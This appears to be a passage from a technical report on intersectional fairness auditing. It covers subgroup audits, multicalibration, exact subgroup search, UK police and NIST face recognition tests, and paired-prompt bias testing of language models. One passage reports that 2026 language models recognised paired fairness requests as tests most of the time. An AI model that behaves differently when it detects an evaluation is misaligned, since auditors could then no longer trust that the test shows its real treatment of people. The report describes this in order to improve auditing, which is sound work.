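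Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can solve agnostic learning quickly in every case, even for simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes, so the same is true of auditing. Shortcuts such as linear regression often work on real data, but failing to find a violation with one does not prove that none exists.

### What the game found on real data

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tried the game on four datasets. One describes 1,994 American communities, and the task is to predict which have high rates of violent crime. The groups here are sets of communities with a similar racial make-up, not sets of people. A classifier trained only for accuracy had an error rate of 12% and a largest violation of 0.026. A violation of that size could mean a gap of 26 percentage points in false positive rates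 for a group whose actual negatives are a tenth of the data. The game reduced the violation to below 0.005, but the error rate rose to 16%.

They also trained models to be fair on each attribute separately. On three of the four datasets, these models did much worse on combined groups than models from the game. On the fourth, which covered law students, the models that were fair on single attributes were also fair on combined groups. Fairness on single attributes can hide failures on combined groups in real data, as in the constructed interview example, but it does not always.

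The game did not always settle. On income data, it was still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds. All the results also come from the training data, so they don't show how fair the models would be to new people.

To check whether the auditor was missing violations, they ran the crime task with only two attributes, the shares of white and Black residents, and measured 400 groups directly. The largest violation fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 within about 1,300 rounds. The early corrections overshot, so false positives went from being more common in mostly white communities to being more common in mostly Black ones by the seventh round. The check suggests that the auditor works well with two attributes, but it is little evidence that it does so with the 18 in the main experiment.

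### Multicalibration

Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no. A model that predicts disease risk is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it scores at 30% turn out to have the disease. A score can be calibrated for a group and still be unfair to some of its members. Suppose half of a community is certain to repay a loan and the other half is certain not to. A lender that scores everyone's chance of repaying at 50% is calibrated for the community as a whole, but its score is too low for the half who will repay.

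Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated within every group in an allowed class. For each group and each score v, the condition is:

|average true probability among group members with score v − v| ≤ α

The tester chooses the tolerance α. The definition also exempts up to a fraction α of each group, because some scores apply to very few people. The method for meeting the condition is basically a loop.

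1. Start with a score for everyone, either 50% or the output of an existing model.
2. Look for a group and a narrow band of scores where the average score differs from the share of people with the outcome by more than the tolerance.
3. Shift those people's scores by the difference, keeping them between 0% and 100%.
4. Repeat until no such group and band remain.

For example, if 200 women over 60 have risk scores of about 30% but 100 of them have the disease, the loop raises their scores to about 50%. This may upset the calibration of another group that includes them, such as all women. But the loop eventually stops, because each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities overall.

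The limit is easiest to calculate for a simpler version that corrects only each group's average score. Correcting a group lowers the average squared error by the group's share of the population times the square of the correction. If every group is at least 5% of the population and the tolerance is 5 points, each correction lowers the error by at least 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125. Starting from 50% for everyone, the error is at most 0.25, so there can be at most 2,000 corrections, however many groups there are. (This assumes exact measurements.)

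When the full loop ends, the guarantee covers every large enough group in the class, including overlapping groups and groups that nobody thought to list. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that an existing model can be multicalibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Finding the next violation can still be slow, because in general it is as hard as agnostic learning. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating how far a given model is from multicalibration can be computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated one, so an outside auditor may have a harder task than the developer.

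Multicalibration does not equalise error rates, so a multicalibrated model can still fail the test of Kearns and colleagues. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A multicalibrated model would give Ashkenazi patients higher scores on average, and might wrongly flag a larger share of them, but it could not rely on ancestry alone if other recorded attributes distinguished high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A model can also be multicalibrated to wrong labels, such as records in which doctors missed a disease.

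*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta runs on hundreds of models. Engineers often struggle to define groups, so they specify only the attributes. The program predicts the remaining errors with decision trees, which split people by their attributes and current scores. It uses these predictions to correct the scores, then repeats the process on the corrected scores until results on held-out data stop improving.

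On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced miscalibration across a large collection of automatically generated groups by 56.1% on average, compared with 1.4% for the original loop. On short lists of groups chosen in advance, it reduced miscalibration by 54%, compared with 51% for a rival method that was given the list, and it had the best result on only five of the 11 datasets. A list of groups still seems useful when evaluators know whom they want to protect. Meta's results from live products mostly concern overall performance, so they are weak evidence about combined groups.

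### Slice discovery

Slice discovery identifies parts of the data, called slices, where errors are unusually common, but unlike multicalibration it doesn't correct the model's scores. A simple method measures the error rate for each group defined by a single attribute, keeps the worst groups, adds a second attribute to each, and repeats. This is fast, but it can miss a failing group. In the interview example, women, men, Black applicants and white applicants all had the same invitation rate, so the search would stop before it reached Black women.

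Other methods don't need attribute labels. An image classifier converts each photograph into a list of numbers before it gives an answer, and images that the classifier treats as similar tend to have similar numbers. A program can cluster the photographs by these numbers and compare the clusters' error rates. Someone then looks at the clusters with the highest error rates to work out what the images in each one share. One cluster might contain mostly women in headscarves, even if nobody had recorded headscarves as an attribute, and another might contain blurred photographs.

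A cluster's description is a guess, which evaluators can test by collecting new photographs that fit it. Clustering can also miss a group. If the classifier's internal numbers don't distinguish women in headscarves from other people, those women may be scattered across many clusters.

### An exact search

Němeček and colleagues search attribute combinations without the risk of stopping too early. Their measure, maximum subgroup discrepancy, is the largest difference between any group's shares of two sets of people, such as the applicants a model accepts and those it refuses. If women under 30 are 10% of accepted applicants and 18% of refused ones, their discrepancy is 8 percentage points. To look for gaps in false positive rates, an evaluator can compare flagged and unflagged people among the actual negatives.

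The search uses mixed-integer optimisation, a method for problems where some choices must be whole numbers, such as 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes".

1. Turn every attribute value into a condition, such as "female" or "aged 30 to 39".
2. Give each condition a switch. A person belongs to the group if they meet every condition that is switched on.
3. Set a minimum group size, which was ten people in these experiments.
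4. Run a solver to find the switch settings with the largest discrepancy. The solver can discard many settings at once when it proves that none of them can beat the best group found so far.

If the solver finishes, no group in the class has a larger discrepancy in that data than the one it found. The running time can still grow exponentially in the worst case, so Němeček and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of American census data, including these five.

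| People compared | Records | Attributes | Possible groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californians with higher and lower incomes | 195,665 | 4 | 1,229 |
| Californians with longer and shorter journeys to work | 172,508 | 6 | 47,339 |
| Californians with and without jobs | 378,817 | 11 | 18.4 million |
| Californians with and without public health cover | 138,554 | 12 | 56.0 million |
| Residents of Hawaii and Maine | 13,837 | 14 | 5.8 billion |

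They ran the search on five sample sizes from each dataset, five times each, with a limit of ten minutes. In all but 13 of the 250 runs, the solver found the best group and proved it was the best. This shows that the search is practical, but the runs compared populations and did not test any model's errors, so they don't show whether it finds failures that matter.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* compares this approach with the auditing program of Kearns and colleagues, using samples of 50,000 people from the Californian data. When both searched for linear threshold groups, the mixed-integer search consistently found notably larger violations, so an auditor using the older program could judge a model fair when it was not. The solver had almost three hours for each search, but ten minutes was enough for groups defined by combinations of attribute values. On the full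 employment data, the solver took about 1.3 hours to find a linear threshold group with a larger violation than the older program had found.

The paper also proves that maximum subgroup discrepancy and the size-weighted criterion always select the same worst group. The exact search therefore shares that criterion's weakness and can return a large group with a small gap rather than a small group that the model almost always fails. An evaluator could search for the largest unweighted gap instead, but would get more false alarms from small groups.

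### Checking a found group on fresh data

A search will return a group with the highest error rate even if the model treats everyone equally. Among 10,000 groups of 50 people, each with a true error rate of 10%, about three will have measured error rates of 28% or more by chance alone.

The remedy is to test the worst groups again on people who played no part in the search.

1. Before searching, divide the data into two parts, keeping all of a person's records in the same part.
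2. Search one part, and write down the exact definitions of the few worst groups.
3. Measure those groups on the other part, with intervals and a correction for the number of groups carried forward.
4. If a group has too few members in the second part, recruit more before drawing a conclusion.

With 200 new members, a group whose true error rate is 10% will usually have a measured rate between 6% and 14%, so a real rate of 28% would stand out. The correction in step 3 covers only the few groups carried forward, not the 10,000 searched. But the second part provides a fresh test only once. If evaluators use it to adjust the search and then test on it again, they can again flag groups whose measured error rates are high only by chance.

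The same problem affects models trained with a search. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* used its search to train classifiers within a fixed limit on violations, and had to add constraints for at most 47 groups out of the millions possible. The classifiers stayed within the limit on the training data but often slightly exceeded it on new data, though violations were mostly less than 1.5 times the limit. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk in multicalibration with a technique from privacy research that limits how much any one person's record can affect the result.

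### Combining search with expert choice

A failure that holds up on fresh data may still be hard to interpret. On the commuting data, the mixed-integer search returned "white women" when it used combinations of attribute values, and a formula with 18 weighted terms when it used linear thresholds. A developer can ask why results differ for white women. It is not obvious who belongs to the group defined by the formula, so the developer would have to examine individual members to guess what they share. This is a good reason to prefer combinations of attribute values, even though linear thresholds cover more groups. A group that is hard to describe may still be worth investigating, since its members might share a technical problem such as a faulty camera.

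A search also depends on which attributes were recorded, so it cannot find that a model fails people who care for relatives if the data has no column for caring. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* warns that if unrecorded caring responsibilities explain part of a gender pay gap, equalising results between women and men could disadvantage men who are carers. The choice of age bands can also hide failures. A boundary at 60 would split people aged 58 to 62 between two bands, diluting a failure on them in both.

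Experts can correct some of these faults by choosing which attributes to record, where to divide them and which errors matter. They should also directly test the groups they are worried about, because a search that weights groups by size may never return a small one. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a Python toolkit, can search for the group with the largest discrepancy or check whether the discrepancy for a group the user names is within a tolerance.

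A search can also find groups missing from the experts' list. Suppose a hospital lists women, older patients and patients on Medicaid as groups to test, and a search finds that its X-ray classifier misses disease most often in young men scanned with a portable machine. Radiologists could say whether there is a plausible reason, such as lower image quality in the emergency ward, and the hospital could check the result on new patients. If it holds, the hospital can add the group to its list and recruit enough of these patients to measure the classifier's performance on them reliably in the next version of the test.

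## Face recognition in the UK police database and in NIST tests

Testing only a few groups can be enough to find a serious failure. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, evaluated the software that British police use to search their national collection of custody photographs in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It combined three ethnic groups with two genders to make six groups. At one setting, searches for Black women produced false matches about 25 times as often as searches for Black men, a gap that separate results for ethnicity and gender would have hidden.

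### How the laboratory designed the test

The police search photographs in the Police National Database using Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID software. After a crime, they submit a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone. The software gives each photograph in the database a similarity score and returns a list of candidates, highest score first. If the police set a threshold, only candidates who score above it appear on the list. Officers then review the candidates.

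The laboratory measured two rates. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for someone in the database that find the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for someone who is not in the database that return a candidate.

A false positive directly affects someone in the database, who could become a suspect, rather than the person in the picture. Most candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so a high false positive rate in searches for Black women mainly puts other Black women at risk.

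The pictures show 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each of the six combined groups. It ran 3,513 searches for people in this test database and 3,914 for people not in it.

The report gives separate results for Asian, Black and white people because these are the largest ethnic groups in the national population and in arrest records. This choice reflects how the police use the software, but it favours large groups. The volunteers included 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, but the report has no separate results for them. It also gives results for four age bands, but not for combinations of age with gender or ethnicity.

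### One rate for two very different groups

The laboratory tested false positives for statistical significance at a threshold of 0.8 and correct matches at 0.9. (A match counted as correct if the right person was one of the top two candidates.)

| Group | Volunteers | False positives at 0.8 | Right person found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 83.0% |
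| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| All Black | 111 | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| All Asian | 98 | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| All white | 168 | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| All women | 203 | 3.8% | 92.9% |
| All men | 198 | 1.5% | 90.8% |

The false positive rate of 5.5% for Black people is an average of 9.9% for 60 women and 0.4% for 51 men, so it is far from the rate for either sex. An audit by ethnicity alone would have suggested that Black men had a higher rate than Asian men, when their rate was less than a tenth of Asian men's.

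The gender gap is similarly misleading, because Black women account for about three quarters of the women's rate of 3.8%. Asian and white women together had a rate of about 1.2%, slightly below the 1.5% for men. Among Asian volunteers, men had more false positives than women, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34), and Asian women had the higher rate at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.7.

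Almost all of the Black women's rate comes from the interaction of race and sex. White men had a rate of 0.0%, white women 0.1% and Black men 0.4%, so adding the separate differences for race and sex predicts 0.5% for Black women. The measured rate was 9.4 points higher. In the 2017 *Gender Shades* results for Microsoft, the interaction was nearly two thirds of the error rate for darker-skinned women.

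Missed matches were most common for a different group, Black men. At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives for anyone, but it missed 17% of Black men, compared with about 10% of Black women and 1% of Asian men. The difference between Black men and Black women was just short of statistical significance in the laboratory's test (p = 0.051). The laboratory did not compare Black men with white men directly, but the gap between them was 7.5 points, and its standard errors imply a margin of error of about 6.4 points.

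The threshold caused these misses. With no threshold set, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so it could recognise Black men but gave many of the correct matches lower scores.

It is less clear who suffers from a missed match. If the person in the picture committed the crime, a miss helps them and harms their victims. The police also use these searches to identify missing or dead people, in which case a miss could leave a family waiting for news.

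### How the threshold creates and removes gaps

Changing the threshold changes both the size of the gaps and which error they affect.

| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives: Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| False positives: Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False positives: Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
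| False positives: Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| False positives: white women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False positives: white men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right person found: Black men | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| Right person found: everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

This table could support very different conclusions about the gap between groups, depending on the threshold. At 0.9, every group has the same false positive rate. At 0.8, the rate for Black women is about 99 times that for white women, although the white women's rate is so low that one or two more errors would change the ratio greatly. At 0.7, the ratio is only about five, but the difference has grown from 9.8 percentage points to 56.7. With no threshold, every search returns candidates, and the groups are equal only because they all have a false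 positive rate of 100%.

The National Physical Laboratory accepts a system as equitable if groups do not differ, if their differences are not statistically significant, or if the differences have no real consequence for the people affected. The rule about significance is a weak safeguard. At a threshold of 0.85, Black women had a false positive rate of 1.2% and four of the other five groups had none, but the laboratory judged the variation too small to be significant. With more Black women in the test, the same rates might have been significantly different.

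### Who ends up on the list

The false positive rates do not reflect how often the police search for each group, which also affects how many people are wrongly listed. The laboratory therefore recalculated its results for a mix of searches that matches national arrest figures. The table covers searches at a threshold of 0.7 for people who are not in the database, and counts only the top candidate.

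| Group | Share of false top candidates, equal mix | Share of searches, arrest mix | Share of false top candidates, arrest mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| Asian women | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 7% | 27% |
| White women | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 69% | 29% |

When searches were divided equally among the groups, Black women were wrongly listed most often and white men least often. When searches followed the mix of arrests, white men were the largest group among those wrongly listed, because more than two thirds of the searches were for them. The laboratory concludes that the mix of searches can have a larger effect than bias in the algorithm.

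That is true of the totals, but the algorithm's bias still shows when each group's share of the people wrongly listed is compared with its share of searches. Black women were 1% of the people searched for but 9% of those wrongly listed. Asian men's share of those wrongly listed was almost four times their share of searches, while white men's was less than half of theirs. If the police arrest members of one group more readily than others, that will also affect who is searched for and which innocent people come under suspicion.

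### How far the figures can be trusted

The rate for Black women is based on 60 people. Its standard error is 2.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%. The laboratory seems to have averaged each person's searches before calculating the standard error, because treating every search as independent would have made it less than half as large. Even the low end of the interval is far above the rate for Black men.

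The laboratory did not correct for multiple tests, explaining that corrections can hide real differences and "were not needed in this evaluation". The main tables contain 12 p-values, so the Bonferroni correction would require each to be below about 0.004. The differences by ethnicity would still be significant, as would the difference in false positives between Black women and Black men. The overall gender gap in false positives (p = 0.025) would not, and the differences between age bands (p = 0.005) would narrowly miss the threshold. The lack of a correction therefore affects the result for women in general much more than the result for Black women.

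The report has no three-way results, perhaps because dividing 60 Black women into four age bands would leave about 15 in each. False positives were most common among people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) and rare among those aged 42 and over (0.1%). Young Black women might therefore have a rate well above 9.9%, but the report's results cannot confirm this. The "Asian" category is also broad and includes people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other backgrounds.

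Most of the photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, unlike many frames from a shop's CCTV. Grother (2026), who heads face recognition testing at NIST, warns in the presentation *Face Recognition* that comparing very low-resolution images can produce false matches. The laboratory also tested the software without the officers who review its suggestions, so the results do not show how many errors the officers would catch or add.

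### The police response

The police had known about the problem for over a year when the report came out. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that an earlier review by the laboratory had found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

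According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias but had also cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Those possible matches include both correct and false leads. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about seven correct matches in every 100. The higher threshold was working as intended if most of the leads lost in real searches were false, but the forces had a stronger case against it if poor pictures had pushed many correct matches below it. The police could have found out by checking a sample of the lost candidates against solved cases.

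The Home Office (the ministry responsible for policing) and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police now use, so outsiders cannot tell whether the false positive rate for Black women is closer to 0% or 70%. Forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. By November 2025, they had reported no wrongful arrests from such searches, but nobody knows how many people the police had questioned after a false match.

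In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said the ICO had also not known about the bias until the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The ICO called this disappointing and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

### The replacement algorithm

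The Home Office had already chosen a new algorithm, made by the French company Idemia, for a national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers. Idemia's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's, so their thresholds are not comparable. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a false match was 3,051, so any threshold between them gave perfect results for every group.

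Outside that range, gaps returned.

| Group | False positives at 2,212 | False positives at 2,010 | Right person found at 7,727 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 3.8% | 9.1% | 90.2% |
| Black men | 0.8% | 3.6% | 95.3% |
| Asian women | 2.1% | 5.9% | 96.7% |
| Asian men | 2.8% | 6.7% | 98.3% |
| White women | 1.1% | 3.2% | 94.3% |
| White men | 1.9% | 3.8% | 96.0% |
| Everyone | 2.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |

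Black women again had the most false positives, but the differences between the six groups were smaller than with Cognitec's software at a similar overall rate and were not statistically significant. At a high threshold, the algorithm also missed Black women most often, whereas Cognitec's had most often missed Black men. The worst-served group differed between products, as it did with the face detectors tested on FHIBE.

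A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm had "no statistically significant bias". That is accurate for thresholds in the perfect range, but at a threshold of 7,727 the laboratory found significant differences by gender, by ethnicity and between Black women and Black men.

The perfect range may also shrink in real use. The test database had about 180,000 photographs, while the Police National Database has more than 19 million. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives a rule of thumb for algorithms that compare a picture with each photograph separately:

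false positive identification rate ≈ number of photographs × chance that any one comparison gives a false match

The rule works when the resulting rate is small. Suppose the true false positive rate in the test had been one search in 10,000. The laboratory would probably have seen no errors in its 3,914 searches, but in a database 100 times larger the rate would be about one in 100. Some algorithms keep their false positive rate roughly constant as the database grows, so the police would need to measure the rate on the real database.

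In its *Summary* (2025) of the test, the Home Office says it will base the recommended settings on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and will monitor the service in use. It also says that policing can consider national changes to the settings "as a matter of operational policy". The police chiefs' reversal in 2024 was a decision of that kind. A better algorithm reduces the drawbacks of a fair threshold, but forces can still ask for a lower one.

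### Oversight in 2026

In August 2026 the regulator called on police forces that use face recognition to follow its recommendations (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). On 4 November the government announced new legislation and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology (Home Office, 2026, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*).

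A week later, the police inspectorate for England and Wales published a report on retrospective searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, says that inspectors found the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action.

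These findings weaken the Home Office's main reassurance that trained people review every result. Review protects an innocent Black woman on a candidate list only if the officer treats the match as doubtful. Inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which the laboratory's test mostly left out. The police had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposed the people in them to false matches.

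### Which combinations NIST reports

NIST tests algorithms from companies around the world and publishes the results by demographic group. Its groups differ between tests and between errors.

| Test | Error | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one: do two photographs show the same person? | False matches | 50: sex × five age bands × five regions of birth |
| One-to-one | Missed matches | Regions of birth only |
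| One-to-many: is this person in the database? | False positives and missed matches | 8: sex × four regions of birth |

The 50 groups appear in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025. The tables give the best and worst false match rates among the groups, so a buyer can see how bad the worst combination is. They don't report missed matches for combinations of traits, so they could not reveal a failure like Cognitec's on Black men, where the average for Black people was better than the rate for men.

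The one-to-many test, which uses a database of about 350,000 people, is closer to a police search. NIST's explanation of the results, updated in December 2025, leaves out age, although it acknowledges that age has an effect. Leaving out age could hide large differences. In a one-to-one test of a 2023 algorithm, reported in Grother's presentation, the false match rate was about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, a ratio of more than 200. A table by sex and region would average the older Nigerian women with younger ones.

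NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity because it has no finer records. It selects countries with little recent migration between continents, which excludes the UK and the United States. A British police force could learn from these results that an algorithm performs poorly on West African women, but not how it performs on Black women born in Birmingham, whose families might come from the Caribbean, East Africa or several places.

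NIST's first large demographic study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), did use racial categories, because the American police photographs in it recorded race. One part of the analysis divided white, Black and Asian people by sex into six groups, but it again left out age because the photographs included too few older people. The amount of evidence also varied widely among the six groups, from almost two million same-person comparisons for Black men to about 11,000 for Asian women.

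Unequal numbers in the database affect the one-to-many results too. In one of NIST's examples, East Asian women had a false positive rate about 200 times that of eastern European women. But the database contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had over three times as many chances to find a false match. Dividing each rate by group size reduces the ratio to about 60. NIST publishes both figures because the rate per search describes this database, while the adjusted rate better reflects the algorithm.

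A small group can have the most false positives. In an invented example from NIST, a database contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and two different women are 100 times as likely to match falsely as two different men. If the police run 1,000 searches for women and 1,000 for men, none of whom are in the database, they get about 200 false positives for women and 8 for men.

Across the leading algorithms, NIST finds that false positives are generally more common for women, for people with Asian or African faces, and for the old and very young. But it also finds that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, and that for one algorithm in the one-to-many test, no group's false positive rate was more than three times that of eastern European women. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that NIST's September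 2026 results put different algorithms in the lead but still showed disparities.

The laboratory's results partly disagree with NIST's on age. Cognitec's software had its lowest false positive rate in the laboratory's oldest age band, 42 to 76, while NIST generally finds more false positives among older people. The algorithms differ, and the laboratory's band combines people in their forties with people in their seventies. A separate band for people over 65 might have shown the increase, but few volunteers were that old, and three quarters were 42 or younger.

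NIST advises users to set the threshold so that false positives stay acceptable for the group with the highest rate, instead of on average. In Cognitec's results, the false positive rate for Black women was 1.2% at a threshold of 0.85, and the software still found 95.3% of Black men. A police force that wanted to keep the rate for Black women below 1% would therefore need a threshold slightly above 0.85. A threshold of 0.9 would remove the remaining false positives in the test, but the software would then miss about one Black man in six.

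## Testing language models on combined identities

The police search software has one task and can make two kinds of error. A general-purpose language model might write a play, screen job applicants and answer medical questions, and its output is usually text rather than a yes or no. Evaluators therefore have to decide what counts as a failure before they can compare groups.

A failure might be an unfairly low score for a job application, a stereotype in a reference letter, or a refusal to answer a question that the model answers for other people. A model can treat the same group well on one of these tasks and badly on another. For example, it could give disabled applicants high scores but describe them mainly as inspiring, and an evaluator who recorded only the scores would miss the stereotype.

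Language models also receive information about a person's groups differently, through text. The text can reveal who someone is through a name, a direct statement ("I am a blind woman"), a dialect, or a profile the product has saved about its user. How the text reveals identity can affect the result. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) cites research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models responded more favorably to a stated identity than to indirect signs of the same identity.

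### The paired-prompt method

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Evaluators can test a language model the same way. These are the steps for testing race and gender together.

1. Write a text that reveals no identity, such as a résumé, and fix the instruction that goes with it.
2. Decide what to record, such as a score out of 100, a refusal or the presence of a stereotype.
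3. Make four copies that differ only in the name. Start with a white man's name, change one attribute at a time to get a white woman and a Black man, then change both to get a Black woman.
4. Send each copy in a new conversation, so that the model cannot compare them. Repeat this if its answers vary.
5. Compare the four results for the same text, then calculate the interaction (the part of the combined result that the separate effects don't predict).
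6. Do the same with many texts and many names, and average the results.

The formula for step 5 is:

interaction = Black woman − white woman − Black man + white man

The same arithmetic works for other outcomes. Suppose a model refuses a question about painkillers 2% of the time for a 40-year-old who writes standard English, 4% for an 80-year-old who writes standard English, 5% for a 40-year-old who writes in a dialect, and 15% for an 80-year-old who writes in that dialect. The interaction is 15 − 4 − 5 + 2 = 8 percentage points.

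The copies are otherwise identical, so a difference in how the model treats them can't come from the applicants' qualifications. The method also avoids the shortage of people in small groups, since a tester can make as many copies as needed for any combination. But a thousand copies of one résumé show only how the model treats that résumé. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 applications for each type of decision and five name pairs for each combined group, so their results depend on a few texts and names even though they sent more than 40,000 requests.

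Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring a single-attribute gap. The overall gender gap is the average of the gender gaps among Black and white applicants, while the interaction is the difference between them. If all four groups are equally large and their results equally variable, the interaction's standard error is twice that of the overall gender gap, so a tester needs four times as many texts to measure it as precisely.

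### What else a name changes

A name can suggest someone's class, age or nationality as well as their race and gender. If a model gives lower scores to a set of Black women's names, the scores may reflect the poverty or the generation that those names suggest. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from class.

How common a name is also matters, because a model has seen common names more often in training. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, chose white names to compare with Black ones in two ways, either matching how often the names appear in text or letting white names be more common, in line with the American population. The choice could reverse which race the models favoured in most cases.

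Stating the identity directly avoids this problem, but few applicants write "I am a Black woman" on a résumé, and the model may infer from the statement that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran measured how often models recognise a test. They gave five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, four copies of an application under names associated with different races. In a new session, they showed each model the request it had received and asked what the request was for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, but never did so when the request contained a single application.

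The models were just as likely to suspect a fairness test when the four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Identical text therefore seems to prompt this suspicion even when race does not vary. The models' answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When they offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as one of several possible answers, models chose it for 74% of requests that contained no demographic contrast.

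The models always ranked identical applications equally when shown them side by side, so this format could not reveal a preference. Evaluators can instead show one application at a time, or mix applications of different quality so that no two look alike. But in mixed rankings of four, the applicant listed first gained about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any demographic effect the researchers found. In one of their follow-up tests, the applications with Black names happened to be weaker, which created an apparent penalty that vanished when the researchers compared different names on the same applications.

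### Résumé screening before 2026

Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn text into a list of numbers. A screening program can then pick the résumés whose numbers are closest to those of a job description. The researchers added 120 first names, each with the surname Williams, to 554 real résumés and compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations.

The models favoured white names by a statistically significant margin in 85.1% of cases and women's names in 11.1%. Three models and nine occupations make 27 cases, so these percentages probably represent 23 and three cases. They measure how often a gap was significant, not how large it was, so they do not mean that a white applicant had an 85% chance of being preferred.

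Black men fared worst. In some comparisons, the models favoured the other group over Black men every time, and the University of Washington reports that they never favoured Black men over white men. The models selected white men and white women at similar rates, while Black women did better than Black men. An audit that looked only at gender would have suggested that women needed the most help.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a similar disadvantage with a different method. They created about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, randomly assigned each applicant's education, experience and skills, and asked GPT-3.5 to score each résumé out of 100. The table compares each group's scores with those of otherwise similar white men.

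| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black names | +0.379 | −0.303 |
| White names | +0.223 | 0 |

If the separate effects added up, Black women would score 0.080 points below white men (0.223 − 0.303). They scored 0.379 points above them, so the interaction is 0.459 points, larger than any of the gaps in the table. Black applicants scored higher than white applicants among women and lower among men. These differences nearly cancel, leaving an average race gap of only 0.074 points, so an audit by race alone would have found almost no gap.

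Score differences of a fraction of a point matter when many applicants are close to the cut-off. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would qualify. Compared with similar white men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to qualify, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

The researchers later summarised results for five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). All five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men.

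*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés for six combinations of race and gender with résumés that had no name. The effects varied by model and job. In a human-resources setting, one model penalised only Black men, although that result was not corrected for multiple tests.

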